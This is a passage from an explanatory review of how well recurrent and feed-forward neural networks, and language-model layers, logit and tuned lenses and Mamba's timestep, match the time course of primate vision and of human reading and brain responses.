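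### Networks with a time course

Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues recorded brain activity in 15 people for *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics* (2019). They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, while each person viewed 92 pictures for half a second each. They then applied representational similarity analysis at each moment, producing a sequence of tables for early, intermediate and high-level visual areas.

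If visual processing were a single forward sweep, each distinction should appear in earlier areas first. Simple features such as edges appeared first in early areas, from about 40 milliseconds. But the distinction between living and non-living things peaked in high-level areas at about 160 milliseconds and in intermediate areas later, at about 260 milliseconds. Activity in later areas also helped to predict subsequent activity in earlier ones. Such prediction is weaker evidence than intervening on the connections would provide, but both results suggest that information travels backwards as well as forwards.

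Kietzmann and colleagues then trained networks to reproduce these movies. A pure feed-forward network has no time course, so they gave each unit in their feed-forward models a connection to itself, which let its activity build up gradually. The recurrent models also had connections within and between layers, including backward ones. The researchers enlarged the filters in the feed-forward models to keep the number of parameters similar. They trained all the models on 141,000 other pictures and tested them on the original 92.

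One test was how well each model reproduced the rise and fall of the average difference between responses to different pictures:

| Visual areas | Correlation, feed-forward models | Correlation, recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Intermediate | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| High-level | 0.47 | 0.97 |

The recurrent models also matched the detailed tables better and classified more new pictures correctly, 73.9% against about 64%. But the 2024 criticism of similarity measures applies directly to this study. Because the researchers trained the models on brain data, the results show only that recurrent networks can reproduce the brain's time course, not that they would develop it by learning to recognise objects.

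In *Goal-Driven Recurrent Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream*, Nayebi, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) trained networks only to classify pictures, then compared them with neural recordings from macaques. When a picture appears for 100 milliseconds, a feed-forward network's units switch on, stay constant and switch off again, a pattern Nayebi and colleagues call a "square wave". Once the picture has gone and a fixed delay at each layer has passed, the network can predict nothing, although neurons in V4 and IT are still responding. The best recurrent networks predicted the early responses about as well as a feed-forward network did, and the later ones better.

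Part of this advantage could come from activity fading slowly instead of stopping at once. The researchers therefore tested a network in which each unit's activity faded at a learned rate, but which had no recurrent connections between units. It classified pictures no better than the feed-forward network, and it predicted late responses in V4 and the part of IT nearest V4 less well than most of the recurrent networks.

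They also tested whether the pictures that took IT longest also took the networks longest. A recurrent network produces an answer at each time step, so researchers can record when it first succeeds. For a feed-forward network, they used depth to represent time and spread the layers across the period from 70 to 260 milliseconds, which would give a ten-layer network 19 milliseconds per layer. The better recurrent networks matched IT in which pictures took longest more closely than even a 152-layer feed-forward network did.

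Even in a recurrent network, a step represents no particular length of time until researchers assign it one, as with the program for protein synthesis. Kietzmann and colleagues made each step in their models represent 10 milliseconds, based on estimates of how fast signals travel between visual areas. Because these estimates were independent, the researchers weren't free to pick whatever figure suited their data.

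### Separating recurrence from size

A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a deeper feed-forward network, as can the language models that repeat layers. The advantage of recurrence might therefore come from more steps or more parameters rather than from feedback itself. In the MIT experiment, feed-forward networks with more than 20 layers predicted late IT responses about six percentage points better than eight-layer networks did. A small recurrent network also did better than the eight-layer networks.

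Nayebi and colleagues ran into this problem when they built their models. Adding standard recurrent circuits to a six-layer network made it slightly better at recognising objects. But the recurrent network did little better than a control that had the same number of parameters and ran only long enough to use every connection once. Making the original network wider or deeper helped more. Recurrence had a clear advantage only with specially designed circuits, and the researchers improved them by an automated search over thousands of designs. A typical network from that search was almost as accurate as a feed-forward network with nearly twice as many layers, and had about three-quarters as many parameters.

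The late responses in IT are also harder to interpret than they appear from the MIT figures. When Nayebi and colleagues fitted a new mapping from model to monkey for every 10 milliseconds, very deep feed-forward networks and their recurrent network all predicted late responses less well than early ones, by similar amounts. The shallow feed-forward network did about as well, in relative terms, as a second monkey's neurons. Some late activity may therefore be specific to each animal, so that no model trained on the task could predict it. Nayebi and colleagues say they need data from more animals to be sure.

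Under 3M++, predicting a monkey's neural responses as well as another monkey's responses do would count as success. But this result depended on changing the mapping every 10 milliseconds, so a group of units could stand for one neuron at 150 milliseconds and a different one at 160. That is hard to reconcile with 3M, which requires parts of the model to correspond to parts of the mechanism. For this reason, Nayebi and colleagues used a fixed mapping in their main comparison, where the recurrent networks better predicted the late responses.

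Even the fixed mapping favoured recurrence only under certain conditions. When the picture stayed on throughout for the feed-forward network, but for only 100 milliseconds for the recurrent networks and the monkeys, the feed-forward network slightly outperformed the best recurrent ones on the late responses but did worse on the early ones. No setting allowed it to match the whole response as consistently as the recurrent networks did.

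Two networks that compute the same function can have different mechanisms, as the counting and difference networks for exclusive-or do. Silencing a unit in a recurrent network removes its contribution at every step, while silencing the corresponding unit in the longer feed-forward version removes it at only one. The brain resembles the recurrent version in this respect, because the same neurons fire repeatedly. A network with 152 layers has far more stages than the ventral stream has areas, so most of its layers have no obvious anatomical counterpart.

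Nayebi and colleagues suggest that recurrence lets the ventral stream recognise difficult objects with fewer neurons. In their comparisons, the networks that best matched the brain were accurate and had few units. On this account, size is part of the explanation, because recurrence lets a small system perform as well as a larger one by taking more time. They also cite causal evidence from monkeys that inactivating part of the prefrontal cortex impaired recognition of pictures in which IT identifies the object late.

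### Whether one forward sweep is enough

Defenders of feed-forward models point out that recognition is fast. For the control pictures, the object could be identified from IT activity after about 115 milliseconds, which leaves little time for signals to go back and forth. AlexNet also predicted the first part of the response fairly well. If the phenomenon to be explained is the recognition of easy pictures during the first sweep, a feed-forward network may include most of the relevant causes.

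However, speed doesn't rule out recurrence, because a signal can return from a neighbouring area within a few tens of milliseconds. The challenge pictures also fall within the definition of core object recognition, since monkeys recognised them after viewing them for only 100 milliseconds, although their solutions took 30 milliseconds longer to appear in IT. A defender who excludes these pictures is explaining a narrower ability than the models were meant to explain.

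Experiments on people also suggest that the first sweep is only part of the process. Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, showed pictures in very rapid succession to cut short the activity each one produced. As the pace increased, the first sweep ended sooner, but information about the object's category peaked later. They attribute this later stage to recurrent processing.

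*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* reports a masking experiment that combined electrical recordings with brain imaging. Recurrent processing affected early visual cortex from about 100 milliseconds and a later area at about 175 and 300 milliseconds. In the later area, it shifted the response from mostly intermediate features to higher-level ones.

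Recent evidence from monkeys casts doubt even on the idea of a single first sweep. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, recorded from V1, V4 and IT at the same time while two macaques viewed 1,000 pictures from 100 categories. Activity in V4 at 46 milliseconds helped predict activity in IT at 74 milliseconds, and activity in V4 at 80 milliseconds helped predict activity in IT at 120 milliseconds. In each case, V4 added information that IT's own earlier activity didn't contain.

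The two transfers also carried different information. Anthes and colleagues compared them with an 18-layer feed-forward network and found that the first resembled its early layers and the second its late layers. The order of the network's layers therefore corresponds partly to successive states of one brain area, not only to a series of areas. This complicates the mapping that Cao and Yamins rely on, in which each layer stands for a place in the ventral stream. The evidence is correlational, because nobody blocked either transfer to test the effect on the other or on recognition.

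### What averaging discards

Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses called spikes. Neuroscientists often convert spikes into a rate by counting them in a window of time, and then average the counts over repeated presentations of the same picture. They sometimes average over many cells too. Counting discards when the spikes occurred within the window, averaging over presentations discards how the response varied between them, and averaging over cells discards which cells fired.

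Suppose a neuron responds to a bear with eight spikes in the first 50 milliseconds and two in the next 50, and to a dog with two and then eight. Over the full 100 milliseconds, the rate is 100 spikes per second for both animals. A later neuron sensitive to early spikes could distinguish them, but a model unit whose value represents the average rate could not. Averaging over shorter windows would preserve this difference but would still discard the exact timing of spikes within each window.

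Cao and Yamins defend rates by pointing out that experimenters already use them. Much of the behaviour studied in laboratories is predictable from average rates, and anyone who explains behaviour with such data has accepted that level of detail. This is a fair reply to critics who apply a stricter standard to models than to experiments. But it doesn't show that the experimenters' standard is high enough, and Cao and Yamins themselves describe their abstractions as provisional.

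Anthes and colleagues measured how much averaging can discard by training classifiers to identify a picture's category from activity in IT. With 100 categories, guessing would succeed about 1% of the time:

| Activity available to the classifier | Type of classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best single 10-millisecond window | Linear | 23.5% |
| Average from 70 to 170 milliseconds | Linear | 24.6% |
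| The same average | Recurrent | 25.4% |
| Sequence from 50 to 240 milliseconds, shuffled | Recurrent | 30% |
| The same sequence in the right order | Recurrent | 42.5% |

The recurrent classifier did only slightly better than the linear one when both received the average, so its greater complexity doesn't explain the 42.5%. Some of the improvement might come from the full sequence covering a longer period than the average does. The shuffled sequence covers the same period as the full one but gave only 30%, so the remaining 12.5 percentage points must come from the order of the activity.

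The main recordings measured local field potentials, which combine the electrical activity of many cells near an electrode, so they don't directly test individual spikes. The recurrent classifier also did best on spikes recorded from small groups of neurons. But as with probing in artificial networks, a classifier can extract information that the system never uses. To satisfy 3M, a model needs to represent the order of activity within IT only if that order affects what the monkey recognises.

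By 2026, many researchers regarded the treatment of time as a major gap in these models. In *Modeling Dynamic Computations in the Primate Ventral Visual Stream*, Dunnhofer, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) review research in which monkeys were mostly shown briefly flashed still images and their responses were averaged over time. They say feed-forward networks approximate those averages better than earlier models did. To model how responses unfold, they call for recurrence across several brain areas, realistic interactions between excitation and inhibition, and training goals that involve time. They also want models to handle moving objects and eye movements, which change the visual input over time, in addition to the changes the brain produces by itself. Anthes and colleagues note that feed-forward networks are still the predominant models.

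The most helpful experiment would be of a kind the MIT researchers had already described, in which a particular recurrent pathway is disabled. Their measurements predict which pictures should then become harder to recognize. If silencing feedback to IT impaired recognition of the challenge pictures but not the control pictures, a model of how the brain recognizes the challenge pictures would need something that corresponds to that feedback, while a model for the control pictures might not.

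## Language models and the timing of human reading and judgement

A person trying to recall the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago, its largest city, before answering Springfield. A language model answers the same question in one pass through its layers, and researchers can check whether Chicago scores higher than Springfield at an intermediate layer. If it does, the layers might correspond to stages in a person's thinking, and the number of layers might correspond to the time the person takes. Several recent studies test parts of this idea against reading times, keystrokes, mouse movements and brain recordings.

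### Reading an answer from each layer

A transformer normally converts only its last layer's vector into probabilities. It rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score (a *logit*), and applies softmax. The *logit lens* applies the same steps to the vector from an earlier layer:

p_l = softmax(Norm(h_l) · W)

Here h_l is the vector after layer l, Norm is the rescaling, and W is the matrix the model uses for its final output. Suppose there are only two tokens, "Springfield" and "Chicago", whose scores are the first and second numbers in the vector, and that we can ignore the rescaling. If the vector is (1, 2) after layer 10 and (3, 2) after layer 20, the lens gives Springfield a probability of 27% at layer 10 and 73% at layer 20.

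The logit lens probably works because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a middle layer's vector often represents information in roughly the same way as the last layer's. But the representation can change from layer to layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the logit lens showed nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The paper's alternative, the *tuned lens*, succeeded on the same model. It adds a linear transformation for each layer, trained to bring that layer's predictions close to the model's final ones.

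With either lens, the researcher, not the model, computes the intermediate probabilities. The model's next layer receives the whole vector rather than a prediction of Chicago. As with probing, researchers must intervene on the model to show that later layers use what the lens reveals.

### Springfield and Chicago

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, applied the logit lens to 18 language models, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and to two vision models. The study covered six domains: recalling capitals, choosing a capital from two cities, sorting animals into categories, completing sentences that go against gender stereotypes, judging syllogisms, and recognising objects in distorted pictures.

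In five of the domains, each item had a correct answer and an incorrect one. For some items the incorrect answer was a tempting competitor, like Chicago. For others, such as France with Paris and Marseilles, it wasn't. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the log probability of the incorrect answer from that of the correct one. The result, D, is positive when Springfield is ahead and negative when Chicago is. These invented figures show how it might develop in a model with six layers:

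| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.3 | −1.0 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

*Change of mind* measures how far the model moves away from the wrong answer. If m is the lowest value of D, and m is negative, then:

change of mind = min(0, D at the last layer) − m

Here m is −2.5, which means Chicago is about 12 times as probable as Springfield at layer 3. D ends above zero, so the change of mind is 0 − (−2.5) = 2.5. The change of mind would have been 2.0 if D had ended at −0.5, and 0 if Chicago had never been ahead.

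*Time to decision* is the first layer from which the correct answer stays level or ahead through the final layer. In the example this is layer 5, because the lead at layer 1 doesn't last. If there is no such layer, the time to decision is the model's total number of layers.

Both measures were generally higher for items with a tempting competitor, although change of mind was not higher for the gender sentences or the syllogisms. On capital-city items with a competitor, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 typically favoured the wrong city in its middle layers and the right one later. The smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the wrong city throughout, and the largest, Llama-3.1 405B, favoured the right one throughout. Medium-sized models therefore showed the largest changes of mind.

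The second experiment compared the models with people. In one task, 56 people typed the capitals while the researchers recorded every keystroke. Hu and colleagues first predicted measures such as the number of backspaces from the probabilities at a model's last layer, then added one measure of how the probabilities had developed across layers. In many cases this improved the prediction, and it often still did when they started from a middle layer instead of the last. In many other cases the layer measures explained almost nothing.

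Larger models tended to explain more of the variation in people's accuracy and response times when the task was to choose between two cities or judge a syllogism, but less when it was to categorise animals.

Time to decision is a position in the sequence of layers, not a length of time. These models run all their layers on every question, so a model takes as long to answer when it settles on Paris at layer 5 as when it settles on Springfield at layer 50, whereas a person who settles sooner can start typing sooner. The correlation may also arise because the same features, such as a famous city that isn't the capital, make a question hard for both models and people. Hu and colleagues make roughly this modest claim, and say they don't aim to match particular layers with particular moments in a person's thinking.

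### Fast and slow measures of reading

Reading research offers a more direct test because it has measures that reflect earlier and later stages of processing. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, used four:

- gaze duration, how long the eyes stay on a word before first leaving it, typically about 200 milliseconds
- self-paced reading time, how long a reader takes to press a button for the next word
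- the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears
- the MAZE task, which times how long a reader takes to choose the plausible continuation from two words

They predicted these from *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. They used the two lenses to calculate surprisal at each layer of 21 models and checked how much it improved predictions based on word length, word frequency and the surprisal of the two preceding words.

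The clearest contrast comes from a set of stories for which both self-paced reading and MAZE times exist. The figures show the average improvement in fit with the logit lens, and higher is better:

| Layers, from first to last | Self-paced reading | MAZE |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 23.59 | 1.63 |
| Second fifth | 23.75 | 4.26 |
| Third fifth | 21.16 | 8.22 |
| Fourth fifth | 13.37 | 18.19 |
| Last fifth | 7.11 | 31.81 |

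Across 15 datasets, gaze duration and self-paced reading generally matched earlier layers, while the N400 and MAZE matched later ones. One exception was a dataset in which gaze duration fitted best in the last fifth of layers. In another dataset, the N400 fitted best in the first fifth with the logit lens but in the last fifth with the tuned lens. The pattern didn't clearly extend to other measures, such as the time readers spend on a word when they return to it.

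Late layers help to predict how strongly the brain responds to a word in a window around 400 milliseconds. The N400 data record the size of this response, not when it occurs, and the analysis does not convert layer numbers into times. The results therefore do not show that early layers correspond to 200 milliseconds and late ones to 400.

Depth may also track the use of context rather than time. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from early layers resembled that of a simple model that uses only the preceding word, while surprisal from late layers resembled that of a large model that uses much more context. The MAZE task seems to require more use of context than ordinary reading, so its match with late layers could reflect the fact that both use more context, even if layers had no relation to stages in time. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*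 (2026) similarly describes depth as a dial between the identity of a word and the passage around it.

The best layer also depends on what information researchers extract from it. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) used a 24-layer model to compare reading-time predictions from surprisal with predictions from a layer's whole vector. On one set of English texts, the whole vector worked best at layer 2 and logit-lens surprisal at layer 24, whether they were predicting the first fixation on a word, gaze duration, or total reading time, which includes later returns to the word. If depth measured time, the best layer would have been later for total reading time than for the first fixation, with either method. Tsipidi and colleagues nevertheless see a link between depth and stages of reading, because whole vectors from early layers did best on the early measures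 and surprisal did best on total reading time. Their results also varied considerably between languages.

### Mamba's step size

Mamba is a recurrent language model that processes a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. Its equations come from a description of memory changing continuously, which the model approximates in steps. Most models of this kind use steps of a fixed size, but Mamba calculates a new size, Δ, for each token:

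Δ_t = log(1 + exp(w · x_t + c))

Here x_t is the vector for the current token, and training sets w and c. The formula always gives a positive number. For a single number in memory, h, a simplified version of the update is:

h_t = a^Δ_t · h_(t−1) + Δ_t · b_t · x_t

In this line x_t is one number from the token's vector, b_t also depends on the token, and a lies between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5 and w · x_t + c is −2, the step size is about 0.13 and the memory keeps 92% of its old value. If w · x_t + c is 2, the step size is about 2.13 and the memory keeps only 23%, while the new input has about 17 times as much weight as it did at −2, other things being equal. A larger step size thus reduces how much of the old memory the model keeps and increases the weight of the current token.

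In *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) interpret Mamba's timestep, Δ, as the time the model spends on a word, and compare it with self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories. In the best layer of a 64-layer model, Δ explained 22% of the variance in reading times, compared with 21% for surprisal from GPT-2. On a second, eye-tracking dataset, Δ explained no more than about 4% in any layer.

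Simpler predictors also explain much of the 22%. In a smaller Mamba model, word length, frequency, position and GPT-2 surprisal together explained about 53% of the variance in the self-paced data, and adding the best layer's Δ raised this to 54%. The improvement was statistically significant, so Δ contains a little information about reading times that the other predictors lack.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't make Δ a duration in the mechanistic sense. Mamba performs one update per token, with the same arithmetic whether Δ is 0.13 or 2.13, so a larger step takes no longer to compute. Each layer also has its own step size for the same word. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every Δ, replacing a with its square root and halving b would leave the memory exactly the same at every token.

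However, the ratio between two step sizes doesn't depend on the unit, so one could test whether people spend twice as long on a word when Δ is twice as large. The regressions don't test this, because they allow any linear relation between Δ and the logarithm of reading time, and include the step sizes of the two preceding words.

Δ is still a better candidate for part of an explanation than chip speed is, because changing Δ changes what the model remembers and therefore what it predicts. Yamamoto and colleagues disabled the memory of one layer at a time in the smaller model. Disabling either of the two layers whose step sizes best predicted self-paced reading times badly impaired the model's ability to repeat a number from the start of a long text. This suggests that those layers help to carry information over long distances, but the experiment didn't test whether that is why their step sizes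 predict reading times. The researchers acknowledge that they have no principled explanation of why Δ predicts reading times.

### Whether transformers have the wrong organisation

The philosopher Klein (2025) argues in *What do Language Models Model?* that transformers don't process language as people do, however well they imitate human output. He defines a representation's *format* by what one can do to it and what stays the same afterwards. A set, which has no order, is *sublinear*, a list is *linear*, and a tree, in which phrases can contain other phrases, is *supralinear*. Klein takes cognitive science to have shown that human language needs supralinear formats, and argues that a transformer's residual stream supports linear ones at best.

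The main premise is that later tokens can't affect earlier ones, which is also what makes the key-value cache possible. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod", where "fish" is a verb, with "To fish, you are a giant", where it is a noun. A reader has to use the later words to work out which it is and structure the sentence to match. In a left-to-right transformer, the vectors for "fish" are the same in both sentences at every layer, so the model can't go back and attach "fish" to a different structure.

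This doesn't prevent the model from representing the structure elsewhere. When the model reaches "rod", attention can bring information from "fish" and "need" into the current column, which could then record that "fish" was a verb. Klein concedes that his argument is therefore not conclusive. He replies that each later position would have to hold the whole structure so far, and he sees no obvious mechanism for this. But actual sentences have limited complexity, and a column's vector can contain thousands of numbers. The argument is stronger as a limit on where a transformer could keep a tree than as evidence that it has none. Klein archived the draft in August 2025, not entirely happy with it but standing by the general argument.

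Even if Klein is wrong about trees, the "fish" example is a problem for any timetable based on layers. A person who reads "you are a giant" can look back at "fish" and reinterpret it, and total reading time includes the time spent looking back. No layer in the model's column for "fish" can correspond to this reinterpretation, because the column never receives information from the later words. Mamba has the same limitation, since its memory after "fish" is also the same in both sentences. The problem doesn't affect the Illinois example, where the whole question comes before the answer.

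### From layers to milliseconds

Brain recordings give more direct evidence about timing because they show when a response occurs. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with magnetic brain recordings from three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. For nine layers of each model, the study found the moment after the start of a word when brain activity best matched the layer. Deeper layers matched later activity, with an average correlation of 0.99 between depth and time across nine models. Untrained versions showed no such pattern.

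This is strong evidence of a shared order, but the correlation doesn't show how much time each layer corresponds to. It would be 1 if each layer corresponded to 5 milliseconds, and also if each corresponded to 50. Depth alone isn't enough to produce the pattern. In one model, with the same number of layers, the correlation was 0.19 when the input contained no earlier words and 0.93 when it contained 1,000.

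Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, recorded from electrodes on the brains of people with epilepsy who were listening to a podcast. In the temporal pole, an area at the front of the temporal lobe, layer 1 of a 48-layer model matched brain activity best about 100 milliseconds before a word began, and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after. From these figures we can estimate an average of roughly 11 milliseconds per layer. But the layers spanned less time in another language area and had no clear order in one near the auditory cortex, so a single number of milliseconds per layer can't describe even this one model. The match before the word begins is also a problem, because the model computes layer 1 for a word only once it has the word. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that the early match reflects prediction or leftover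 information about earlier words, and that recurrent networks may be a better model of processing within one brain area.

The time at which a response peaks doesn't show how long it lasts, so duration would need separate evidence. Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches*, recorded from two people with paralysis as they attempted to speak. Information about a word lasted about a second longer than information about a single speech sound, and the same small patches of cortex carried information about the previous, current and next words at once. A transformer's vector, by contrast, stays unchanged for as long as the computer stores it, which with a cache can be until the end of the reply.

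To meet the 3M requirement on timing, researchers would have to estimate the conversion from layers to milliseconds using one set of data and test it on another. Suppose that layer 8 of a 32-layer model matches brain activity at 200 milliseconds and layer 24 matches activity at 400. That gives 12.5 milliseconds per layer, so layer 16 should match activity at 300 milliseconds and layer 32 should match activity at 500. No layer would correspond to a response that peaked at 600 milliseconds. A model with twice as many layers would need its own conversion, because similar computations tend to occur at the same relative depth. The researchers would have to explain why one conversion rather than the other describes the brain.

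They would also have to intervene on both the model and people. In the model, they could suppress the representation of Chicago in the middle layers and check whether Springfield becomes the top answer sooner. With people, they could mention Chicago just before asking about Illinois, and make the same change to the model's prompt. If the mention delayed the model's decision by three layers, and earlier experiments had set the conversion at 20 milliseconds per layer, people should take about 60 milliseconds longer to answer. A response deadline would also test this conversion, because people who had to answer before the moment corresponding to the model's decision should say "Chicago" more often.

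If these predictions held across many questions, the number of layers before a decision could represent how long a person takes to answer, although the model would still run all its layers unless it had an early exit. If a delay of three layers corresponded to 60 extra milliseconds for Illinois but 300 for another state, the layer counts might still rank the questions by difficulty, but they wouldn't measure how long people take to answer them.
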